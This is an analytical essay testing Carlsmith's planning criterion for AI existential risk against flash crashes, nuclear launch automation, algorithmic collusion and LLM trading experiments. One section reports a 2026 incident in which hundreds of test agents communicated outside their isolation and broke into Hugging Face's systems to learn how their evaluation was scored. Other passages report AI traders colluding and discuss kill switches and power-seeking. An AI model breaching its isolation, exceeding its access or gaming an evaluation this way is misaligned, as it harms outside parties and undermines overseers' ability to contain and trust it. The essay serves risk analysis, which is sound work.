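An existential catastrophe would have to end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, so a disaster can kill millions of people without being one. Nuclear weapons provide the best argument that a reactive cascade could go that far. Suppose two countries each had a system that automatically launched missiles whenever its sensors detected an attack. A false alarm could launch one side's missiles, and this real attack would trigger the other's. Neither system would need to compare possible futures, because people had already built the weapons and chosen the targets. Smoke from burning cities might then cool the climate and ruin harvests around the world, and this harm could continue for years after both launch systems had stopped working.

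However, a cascade ends when the weapons run out or the equipment that carries it breaks down. A launch rule does not search for survivors, adapt to their defences or stop them from rebuilding. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity and still leave communities far from the targets, whose descendants might recover over centuries. In Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, people lose control permanently because AI systems seek power over them. A nuclear cascade would also require governments to give automatic rules control of large arsenals, which several have promised not to do.

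The disagreement is about whether the physical aftermath alone could cause extinction or a permanent collapse. Scientists dispute how severe the cooling after a nuclear war would be, and nobody can test how well survivors would cope. If governments ever automate nuclear launch, it seems quite possible that a cascade of systems that don't plan could kill millions. An existential catastrophe is harder to rule out than it would seem from the market crashes, but the aftermath would have to cause it, because the cascade itself could not.

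## What changes when the interacting systems can plan?

Planning prevents some interaction failures, but it causes others because each planner has to guess what the other planners will do. In 2010, a planner in place of the mutual fund's program would probably have sold more slowly, and other planners in the market might have bought once the price had fallen too low.

But take the earlier example of eleven firms whose selling rules together produced a fall with no natural end. Suppose one firm replaces its rule with a planner that has access to the other ten rules. If the planner never sells, *g* drops from 1.1 to 1.0, and the price still falls without limit. Unless the planner can wait for a recovery, its best choice is to sell everything before the others start. If all eleven firms install planners like this, each has reason to sell at the first sign of trouble, so their correct predictions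 of the crash make it start sooner.

### Traders that learn to collude

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so that it gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used it to train simulated traders and found that the traders came to make more money than would be expected under competition.

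The simulated market extends a model published in 1985 by Albert Kyle, one of the economists who later studied the Flash Crash. In each round, a few speculators know what an asset is worth and choose how much to trade, while other traders' orders arrive at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price. A speculator who trades heavily therefore reveals what it knows and gets a worse price.

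In a simplified example with invented numbers, two speculators know that an asset is worth $112. The price starts at $100 and rises by one cent for every unit either of them buys.

| First buys | Second buys | Price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

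If each speculator does its best against the other, both buy 400. Both would earn more by buying 300, but then either could gain another 225 dollars by cheating and buying more. Cheating raises the price from 106 to 107.50, so the other speculator can detect it. If the other then buys 400 in every later round, the cheater can do no better than buy 400 too, and earns 200 dollars less per round than when both bought 300. This threat can keep both at 300 without any communication between them.

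*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises two ways that Dou and his colleagues found such restraint can arise. In some markets the traders learn to punish each other, much as in the example. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large. The second way, which Dou and his colleagues call "artificial stupidity", works even in efficient markets. A bold order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck, and a trader that has had such a loss may stop trying bold orders before it learns that they are profitable on average. All the traders learn in the same way, so they all become too cautious, which happens to benefit them.

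Either way, the traders react too weakly to what they know. In the example, the price stops at 106 instead of 108, which leaves it further from the true value of 112. Other investors learn less from the price, and according to the survey, liquidity also falls.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. Whether anyone agreed matters a great deal for deciding if a firm has broken the law, but less for the market, since the price is equally uninformative either way.

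How quickly and reliably such behaviour appears depends on the learning method. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting prices with a more advanced learning method than Dou and his colleagues used. The firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36 per cent of simulations they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to cheat for one round. That many rounds would take 137 years if firms changed their prices daily, but about 14 hours if programs acted once a second. A real market might still change too much in 14 hours for what the programs had learned to work.

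### Do the learning traders plan?

The traders in the study by Dou and his colleagues use Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the program stores a score Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each round it moves the score towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + ρ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The number α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ sets how much later rewards count. A trained program looks up the scores for its current situation and usually takes the highest-scoring action.

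Dou and colleagues describe these algorithms as model-free. The scores reflect the long-run results of past choices, so a trader can avoid choices that lead to punishment several rounds later. But it does not predict how its order will move the price or how the other trader will respond. If price impact doubled, an engineer could not help it adjust by giving it that information. It would need many more rounds of trial and error. By the adaptation test it is a reactive policy, although closer to planning than a stop-loss order because it compares estimates of future reward.

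Trading programs can learn to threaten and punish each other without planning, so it is risky to infer from their strategic behaviour that they are thinking ahead.

### A run on a simulated fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares how Q-learning programs and language models behave as investors in a simulated mutual fund. The investors must decide whether to redeem, meaning to take their money out early. The fund sells assets to pay those who leave. If the assets are hard to sell, selling them costs money, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

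Suppose ten investors have 100 dollars each in a fund, and the fund uses up 105 dollars' worth of assets for every 100 dollars it pays out early. The remaining assets then grow by 10 per cent, and the remaining investors share them. (These numbers are also invented.)

| How many of the other nine redeem | Payoff from staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110.00 | Stay |
| 5 | $104.50 | Stay |
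| 6 | $101.75 | Stay |
| 7 | $97.17 | Redeem |
| 9 | $60.50 | Redeem |

If all the investors expect the others to stay, they all stay and make a profit, but if they all expect a run, each is right to join it. Even an investor with perfect foresight about the assets can't tell which choice is best without knowing what the other investors believe, unless the assets' prospects are so bad or so good that one choice is best whatever the others do.

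Anand and colleagues put the two kinds of AI investor through several versions of this game.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Investors know the fund's prospects | All redeem below a certain level and all stay above it | All make the same choice when prospects are clearly bad or good, but split in between |
| The fund may also default | Redeem too often, even when prospects are good | Behave much as before |
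| Each investor sees only a slightly inaccurate private signal | Some redeem when they should stay | Mostly switch near the level that theory predicts |

The Q-learning investors' trouble with default is known as the hot stove effect. Suppose staying pays 120 dollars nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays 100. Staying is worth 108 dollars on average. If a program's score for staying has reached 108 and α is 0.2, a single default lowers the score to 86.40, and the program switches to redeeming. It then needs three successful trials of staying to bring the score back above 100. If it tries staying only once in a hundred rounds, this takes about 300 rounds even with no further default. A language model given the odds can calculate the 108-dollar average and stay.

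The language models had a different problem. When the right choice depended on what the others would do, identically prompted models formed different beliefs about that. Some redeemed and some stayed, though each model's reasoning was consistent with its own belief. Private signals helped, even though they gave each investor worse information about the fund, because they gave the models a basis for similar expectations about one another.

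Planning thus replaced one kind of failure with another in this experiment. An observer could not easily predict how many of the language models would leave, and in a real fund even a partial run could force sales at low prices.

The language models are the better candidates for planners here. They reasoned about what each choice would bring, and they handled default risk and private signals roughly as someone comparing expected outcomes would. Anand and colleagues also analysed the models' written reasoning for beliefs about other investors. That reasoning may not show what produced a decision, but the pattern of choices supports it, and memorised textbook answers would not explain why the models made different choices. If the models were planning, they were planning a single decision with clearly stated payoffs, which is much easier than trading through an afternoon like 6 May 2010.

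### Language models in simulated markets

The same survey of market microstructure describes a 2025 experiment in which language models acted as the sellers in a continuous double auction, the kind of trading an exchange's order book allows. The models were more inclined to collude when they could message each other. This inclination also varied between models and changed when their instructions mentioned oversight or urgency.

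This differs from the collusion among Q-learning traders, which developed over many rounds of trial and error, without communication. A language model's training data already covers cartels, so it can propose one in its first message, and the other sellers can understand the proposal. It is still unclear whether a given seller plans, because it might be imitating negotiations in its training data without predicting what its message will achieve. A seller that raised its price only after others had agreed to do the same would be better evidence of planning.

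In 2025, the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models traded through an order book. As instructed, some acted as value investors, some as market makers and some as trend followers. The market sometimes produced sensible prices and sometimes bubbles, and Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could make many agents trade alike.

Markets often work well even when individual traders are foolish, because the mistakes of those who pay too much and those who pay too little tend to cancel out. The survey points out that this argument assumes independent errors, and copies of one language model may all make the same error. In the fund experiment, however, copies agreed when the facts clearly favored one choice but disagreed when they had to guess about one another. A crash may well contain both situations, with every agent reading the same bad news and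 none able to tell whether the others will buy.

### How far firms use such agents

Most financial firms that use AI agents do not let them trade on their own. The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80 per cent of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions, and a person made the decision. Fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or making payments, even counting planned deployments.

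These results cover only the firms that answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full answers, so 2 per cent is about two firms. A few very active traders could still matter, since 16 accounts did nearly a third of E-mini trading in 2010.

Large trading firms appear to be cautious too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent of them were using AI agents, including for some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of human involvement.

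Reinforcement learning is harder to track. Anand and colleagues say that Q-learning is already widely used in algorithmic trading, but a survey question about agents may miss a trained rule inside an ordinary trading program. Nobody outside the firms can say how many trading programs that learn interact with each other on real exchanges.

The British survey also found that three companies accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships through which firms get access to AI models. Agents at competing firms may therefore run on the same model and make the same errors, and an update to that model could change the behaviour of all of them on the same day.

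### What central banks have warned about

Official statements in 2026 describe AI trading agents as a growing risk that has not yet caused a crash. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), one main reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret. But the committee expected the risks to rise, possibly quickly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and markets.

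The committee was also concerned about incentives. A firm that deploys trading agents keeps the profits, while the cost of a market that is more prone to sharp movements falls on everyone. Better planning does not correct this, because an agent that plans perfectly for its owner will ignore a cost that its owner does not pay.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech at the end of June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She worries that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way, especially if their objectives drift from those they were given. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

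Breeden mentions two possible remedies. One is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. This is possible only for systems that have objectives, so it would not have helped with the volume rule of 2010. It would also put a careful firm at a disadvantage if its competitors' agents could still sell first. The other remedy is a market-wide limit or stop, similar to a circuit breaker, for use if faulty models cause a collapse. The economist Brunnermeier refers to a "kill switch illusion" in slides on dependence on AI. He may mean that switching off a system is hard once firms cannot operate without it. A pause in trading avoids some of that difficulty because it stops trades but leaves the agents running.

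Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, he said that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first was about current use and the second about what agents could do. The committee returned to the subject that November and examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

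Tobias Adrian, who heads the capital markets department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in a post published on 23 July that firms with plenty of expertise may still find it hard to account for what their AI strategies did in a period of stress, as Central Banking's *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times* reports. The post, which also appeared as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, calls on supervisors to strengthen their oversight of AI. But Adrian warned in an interview that rules based only on bad outcomes could stifle productivity gains, according to Pinol's *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*.

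These officials have access to information that firms do not publish, so their view of current use deserves some weight. Their forecasts rest on much weaker evidence, mainly simulations and comparisons with earlier crashes. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, likewise treats Breeden's warning as concerning plausible future harm.

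### The attack on Hugging Face

A harmful interaction among capable agents has already happened outside finance. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while the AI company OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

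The trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash affected one another through prices and volumes, and the crash served none of their purposes. The agents in July 2026 instead shared information, and hundreds of them worked towards the same result. Breaking into another company's systems to learn about a test also takes a series of steps that make sense only because of what they lead to, like buying a ticket for a later flight. By Carlsmith's standard this is good evidence of planning, though METR had to infer the agents' aim from their behaviour and reasoning.

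The case is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work, because the test itself was about hacking. About 500 of the agents did not join in. The case also does not show that trading agents would break through their controls to make a profit.

Stopping the agents was different from pausing a market. The exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini for five seconds without knowing who was selling or why, because every order passed through its computers. No single body controlled both OpenAI's test and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

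A short pause would also have been less useful than in 2010, when the market recovered because buyers returned. A cyberattack has no equivalent. If the agents still have the same aim and access when the pause ends, they can carry on, and if someone has blocked one route, a planner can look for another. Containing them means finding every agent involved, cutting off its access and checking what it has already changed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

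## Are flash crashes inside or outside what the criterion is meant to capture?

Flash crashes fall outside the danger Carlsmith's argument concerns, which is AI systems taking control from nearly all of humanity and keeping it. But they refute the broader claim, easily confused with his, that only AI systems that plan can do serious harm.

The case against the planning criterion runs as follows:

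1. Some trading programs did great harm.
2. Those programs did not plan.
3. The planning criterion implies that only AI systems that plan are dangerous.
4. So the planning criterion is false.

The second premise is well supported. Nobody outside the firms knows whether the high-frequency traders' programs planned, but Knight's faulty router did not, and one exception is enough to refute a claim about all dangerous systems. The first premise is also true if a loss of 460 million dollars counts as great harm. But the conclusion follows only if "dangerous" in the third premise refers to the same kind of harm as the first premise. The word could mean doing great harm of any kind, seeking power, or causing an existential catastrophe.

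### Do only planners do great harm?

Knight's loss shows that a system can do serious harm without agentic planning, but Carlsmith never claims otherwise. He expects that people will build many AI systems that lack planning or strategic awareness, and that some of these will have large effects on the world. In one of his examples, an AI system running an electricity grid is meant to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but he considers this kind of harm irrelevant to existential risk.

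His fourth premise is that some AI systems will seek power in ways that have a high impact, and he suggests more than 1 trillion dollars of damage in total as a rough threshold. The threshold applies only to damage from AI systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives, so damage from a faulty router would not count, whatever its size. The Flash Crash is therefore further from his argument than the size of its losses makes it look. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the US stock market's loss on 6 May 2010 at about a trillion dollars, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives almost the same figure, but most of that was a paper loss.

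Carlsmith also distinguishes systems that break from systems that competently do the wrong thing. He compares the first to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to an employee who steals from the company. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market and loses it by misjudging a share, the fault is in its skill rather than its objectives. He calls only the competent pursuit of a wrong objective "misaligned" behaviour. Knight's router broke, and the mutual fund's program in 2010 carried out its users' unwise instructions.

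### Do only planners seek power?

Carlsmith includes planning in his definition to pick out the systems to which the argument from instrumental convergence applies. The argument is that a planner with almost any objective and a good enough model of the world can work out that more power would help it. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing capacity or influence over people. The planner therefore has a reason to keep itself running, prevent changes to its objectives, improve its abilities and acquire resources.

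The argument doesn't apply to the fund's program. A longer trading day or a way to prevent the exchange's five-second pause might have helped it complete the sale. But the program multiplied the last minute's volume by 9 per cent, and the result of that calculation didn't depend on whether either would be useful.

Even the execution algorithms that plan would gain little from power. They choose between selling schedules, so they cannot decide to acquire more computing capacity, and their objective ends when the order is complete. Carlsmith thinks such short-term objectives weaken the incentive to seek power, because power often takes time to become useful. But he warns that a very capable system could still do a lot of harm in a short time.

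So no trading program in these cases sought power, and the crashes are not counterexamples to this version of the claim. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that comes closer. The company trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it.

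It is unclear how much these programs planned. If they were repeating behavior that trial and error had reinforced, then systems can learn to take control of resources without planning to. The Q-learning traders that learned to punish one another also suggest that this is possible.

The claim holds if seeking power means acting to gain control because control will help with some further objective. A trained habit of locking up ramps would not qualify. But the claim is then nearly true by definition, and we learn little from it about how much control a system without plans could end up with. Carlsmith considers restating his argument in terms of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, which would make it depend less on planning, but he thinks it is strongest when it relies on planning. That seems right for unfamiliar situations, since a planner can find a new way to gain power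 when no trained habit applies.

### Could only planners cause an existential catastrophe?

This version is closest to the planning criterion, though still stronger than what Carlsmith says. He calls power-seeking the "most salient route" to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, and he grants that there are other reasons to worry about AI, including other existential risks. A single exception would refute the "only" in this version without refuting his argument.

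He concentrates on power-seeking for two reasons. First, the harm from systems that don't seek power "is more easily limited by the power they already have". Second, such systems will not try to keep that power when people try to stop them, just as nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. He finds it hard to see why people would then fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity.

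We can write this reasoning as a rough formula. Let *r* be the harm a system does per minute, *T* the number of minutes until somebody stops it, and *W* the most harm it could do with the power it already has. The total harm is then

L = rT or W, whichever is smaller.

For Knight, *r* averaged about 10 million dollars a minute and *T* was 45 minutes. If staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss might have been about 50 million dollars. The router did nothing to make *T* longer. A planner that seeks power can try to increase all three numbers. It can raise *r* and *W* by acquiring resources. It can raise *T* by hiding or copying itself, and if it succeeds completely, nobody ever stops it.

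The formula is harder to apply when systems respond to one another. The fund's program could sell at most 75,000 contracts. But in the earlier model of the price loop, a first sale of 1,000 contracts could lead to sales of 10,000, because other programs sold as the price fell. The relevant *W* is the combined power of every system that might respond. Usually nobody has added it up, so it's easy to underestimate the harm a simple program can set off. That combined power still limits the harm, and in 2010 the limit was very far below anything that could threaten humanity.

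Self-copying systems are a more serious difficulty. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary machines that turn everything into copies of themselves) resemble power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear contamination does, but lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Yet a pathogen starts with almost no power and gains more by spreading, and it can evolve resistance to the drugs people use against it. Neither requires a plan, so *W* and *T* can both grow without one.

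If a pathogen could end humanity, planning is not necessary for an existential catastrophe in general. But the planning criterion concerns AI systems, so a direct counterexample would have to be a program that copied itself, adapted and did comparable harm without planning. The trading programs had nothing like this ability. Each crash used up existing orders, money and willing sellers, and nothing in the market was producing more.

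### Can people hand a simple rule too much power?

Carlsmith's reasoning is reassuring only if a non-planning system's existing power is modest. People decide how much power to give such a system, and they could connect a very simple rule to something very destructive, which would make *W* enormous from the start.

Hammond and colleagues describe a real system of roughly this kind, which they present as automatic and largely irrevocable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had killed or disabled the country's leaders. But the journalist David Hoffman, whose history they cite, writes that officers in a deep bunker still made the final decision. Perimeter may therefore be better evidence that a government can be tempted to automate a launch than that one has fully done so.

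Carlsmith would probably reply that such a rule is dangerous because of the weapons people attached to it, and that people can avoid the danger by not attaching them. The rule will not look for more weapons or hide from an engineer trying to disconnect it. He might add that deliberately handing over power is a different subject. His report is about AI systems that impose their control on people, and he does not assume that people should always keep power for themselves.

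This is a good reply when people can take the power back, but sometimes they can't do so in time. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, and the system didn't block them from doing so, but they trusted the system.

People may also depend on a system too much to switch it off. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that stopping an AI agent could be difficult if doing so would cause other systems to fail or put its user at a disadvantage against competitors. Knight faced a small version of this problem, since switching off its router would have disrupted other trading. Such a system does not need to protect itself, because people have their own reasons to keep it running.

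In other cases, people remove the override on purpose. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy best if the enemy believes that nobody will back down. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be believable only to the extent that a person cannot intervene, which gives people an incentive to delegate them to machines. The machine's owners then disable the off switch themselves, so the machine doesn't have to find a way to do it, as a power-seeking planner would.

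These cases weaken Carlsmith's claim that people would correct the problem in time. They don't show that the harm would be existential. For nuclear weapons, that would depend on the aftermath of the war.

A person may also supply the planning. The Stuxnet worm, which Chin uses as a precedent for future cyberattacks with AI, reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Its developers chose the target and worked out how to reach it, and the program carried out their instructions. A much more capable tool could make a person with terrible aims far more dangerous, even if the tool never compared possible futures. Someone who checked only whether the software plans would pass it as safe. This is a fair objection to using the criterion as a complete safety test, but Carlsmith's argument covers only behaviour that a system's designers did not intend.

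Reactive systems can also matter to his argument because a planner could exploit them. He notes that a misaligned AI system might find it easier to seek power in a highly automated economy, where it could use infrastructure that does not rely on people. Navinder Sarao's spoofing exploited other traders' reactions in a similar way, on a very small scale. A planner that could trigger a cascade at a chosen moment would have more power than its money or equipment alone would give it.

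### Could the market itself be the planner?

If the whole market counted as a planner, the Flash Crash would be a case of harm by a planner after all, and the counterexample would fail for a different reason. Carlsmith, who allows planners whose parts do not plan, imagines a company that automates the long-term planning of its chief executive with several programs:

- One predicts how a given plan would affect the company's earnings.
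- Another generates plans that the first program rates highly.
- A third predicts whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical.
- A fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further programs.

None of them is trying to raise earnings within the law, but the combination does exactly that.

Unlike that combination, the market of 6 May 2010 was not designed to plan. This does not settle the question, because Carlsmith thinks goal-directed behaviour could also arise by accident when systems interact in unexpected ways. For example, one termite cannot build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it is trying to, but Hammond and colleagues observe that we can predict a great deal about a colony by assuming that it has this goal. They assign goals to a group only when doing so helps to predict what it will do, which is close to Carlsmith's standard for planning.

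We can apply that standard to the crash by proposing an objective for the market and checking what it predicts.

| Proposed objective | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Push prices down | Heavy selling resumes after the five-second pause and prices keep falling | E-mini prices steadied and then rose |
| Keep trading going | Firms stay in the market or others quickly replace them | Many firms' systems paused, and some firms left |
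| Keep prices close to what shares are worth | Buyers step in well before prices become absurd | Accenture shares sold for one cent |

The last objective predicts prices fairly well on an ordinary day. If a company announces a valuable discovery, we can expect its shares to rise even if we don't know who will buy them. But much of this happens because people forecast what companies will earn and trade on their forecasts. Carlsmith classes agent-like groups made up mainly of people, such as companies and nations, as human rather than artificial. He would have to decide whether a market of people and programs counts as human or artificial.

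Even if we call the market an artificial planner with accurate prices as its objective, the crash was a failure to achieve that objective. A power-seeking planner is frightening because it might succeed at something people do not want, and the events of that afternoon were not a success under any plausible objective. So the crash gives us no reason to treat the market as a dangerous planner.

Future markets could be different if most traders were capable AI agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and none in simpler systems that was an obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example among advanced agents, but those agents seem to have been able to plan individually. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a crowd of simple programs could plan collectively.

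### Are interaction failures a risk of their own?

Several writers on AI risk treat interaction failures as a danger that deserves separate attention, and some use the Flash Crash to explain why. They mostly do not present the crash as an objection to the planning criterion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the crash in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mainly about AI systems that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. He takes it to show that simple parts can interact in unexpected ways. He also observes that a program will keep following a normally sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as happened when high volume stopped being a sign of liquidity. He adds that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange had installed a safeguard that could act without waiting for a person. These lessons apply to automation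 in general, whereas Bostrom's main argument about superintelligence, like Carlsmith's argument, is about systems that pursue goals.

His point about the failed assumption also applies to planners, and the problem can be worse with them because they might manipulate the badly chosen measure. The fund's program did not try to change trading volume. A planner with the same limit of 9 per cent of volume, and the objective of finishing the sale quickly, might arrange for other traders to pass contracts back and forth so that volume rose and it could sell more.

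Hammond and colleagues use the crash as their main example of a feedback loop between automated systems. They argue that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact, and that errors that are tolerable in one system can compound in a network. Competition makes this worse by rewarding speed. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order will lose business to firms that don't, so every firm ends up with programs that act faster than anyone can supervise.

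Chan and colleagues make the same comparison more briefly, as a reason to keep track of which AI agents people are using and how those agents interact. The two works share several authors, including Alan Chan and Lewis Hammond, so we should not count them as independent assessments of the crash. The crash is also an imperfect example of what worries Chan and colleagues. They judge how agentic a system is by how little its designers specify its behaviour, how goal-directed it is, how directly it affects the world and how long it can pursue a goal. The volume rule of 2010 affected the world directly, but its designers had specified its behaviour completely. The crash is evidence about feedback loops, but we need other evidence to know whether more capable agents would avoid them or make them worse.

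Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, compulsory pauses and a return to earlier strategies when a group of systems starts to behave abnormally. The five-second pause in E-mini trading supports compulsory pauses. Returning to earlier strategies needs care, because going back to older software made Knight's failure worse.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, goes further in a 2021 essay on "robust agent-agnostic processes", which would continue in much the same way if somebody replaced any one participant. In his main scenario, companies automate their management and trade mostly with one another. Each does its job well, but people gradually lose the ability to understand or stop them, and the companies eventually use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch concludes that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough.

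The Flash Crash supports that conclusion on a small scale, since the fund's program did what its owner wanted. Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about priorities. In a footnote he says that he would feel substantially better if people could reliably make a single AI system behave as its designers intend, but he doesn't argue the point. They disagree about whether good behaviour by each system would leave people in a strong enough position to manage the whole. However, Critch's scenario does not contradict the planning criterion. A program that runs a company for years would almost certainly have to plan, so the scenario shows how planners might destroy humanity without any one of them setting out to take power. A market of reactive programs could not build the farms, factories and defences that make Critch's companies so hard to stop.

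In a 2019 article, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse puts too much focus on the last step before the harm. They recommend also taking a "structural" perspective, which means examining how technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions, and how those conditions affect the way people use technology. They compare this to studying an avalanche by asking why the slope was so steep instead of what set off the snow.

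This fits the Flash Crash well. The fund's order set off the fall, but the market was unstable because few buyers had capacity to spare and no firm had a duty to keep buying. A regulator who thought only about the fund would have banned its crude selling rule and left those weaknesses in place. A structural explanation is still compatible with the planning criterion, because it describes the conditions for a disaster, while the criterion concerns which systems could cause one. Carlsmith needs both, and lists competition among the main factors that might lead people to deploy dangerous AI systems.

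The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh poses the most direct challenge to the criterion by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A takeover by a superintelligent system would be decisive. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it does not recover. None of the systems involved needs to seek power in this case, and some might not plan at all.

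The answer depends on whether the damage builds up. Suppose a society's resilience is measured from 0 to 100, and a shock removes 10 points each year. If people repair all of the damage before the next shock, resilience returns to 100 every year. If they repair only 6 points, it falls by 4 a year and reaches zero within 25 years, even though the shocks are all the same size. The Flash Crash looks like the first case, because prices recovered quickly and the reforms that followed probably left the market better protected than before, though some loss of trust may have remained. An accumulative catastrophe would need shocks that permanently damaged people's ability to make such repairs worldwide.

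Chin nevertheless uses the Flash Crash as a historical precedent for gradual loss of control, which he defines much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk. He contrasts it with sudden loss of control, in which a single AI system is competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Gradual loss involves many systems, nobody intends it, and it follows no simple chain of cause and effect. He sees this pattern in automated trading, which spread through the market over several years and then produced a collapse within minutes. He acknowledges that nobody died or lost their autonomy in the crash.

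This is a fair account of how a hidden weakness can build up slowly and appear suddenly, but the Flash Crash is a weaker precedent for the loss of control. In Chin's scenario, AI systems take over people's jobs, people can no longer afford what they need to live, and humanity loses its autonomy. Nothing in the Flash Crash corresponds to those later steps. The exchange halted trading when necessary, and people changed the rules afterwards.

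Chin also says that the crash showed how interacting algorithms can have "catastrophic consequences", but it came nowhere near the several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order in his own definition of a catastrophic risk. His definition shows how much the planning criterion depends on the choice of threshold. An automatic nuclear launch rule could cause a catastrophe of that size without planning, so a criterion that covered every such catastrophe would have to include some systems that do not plan.
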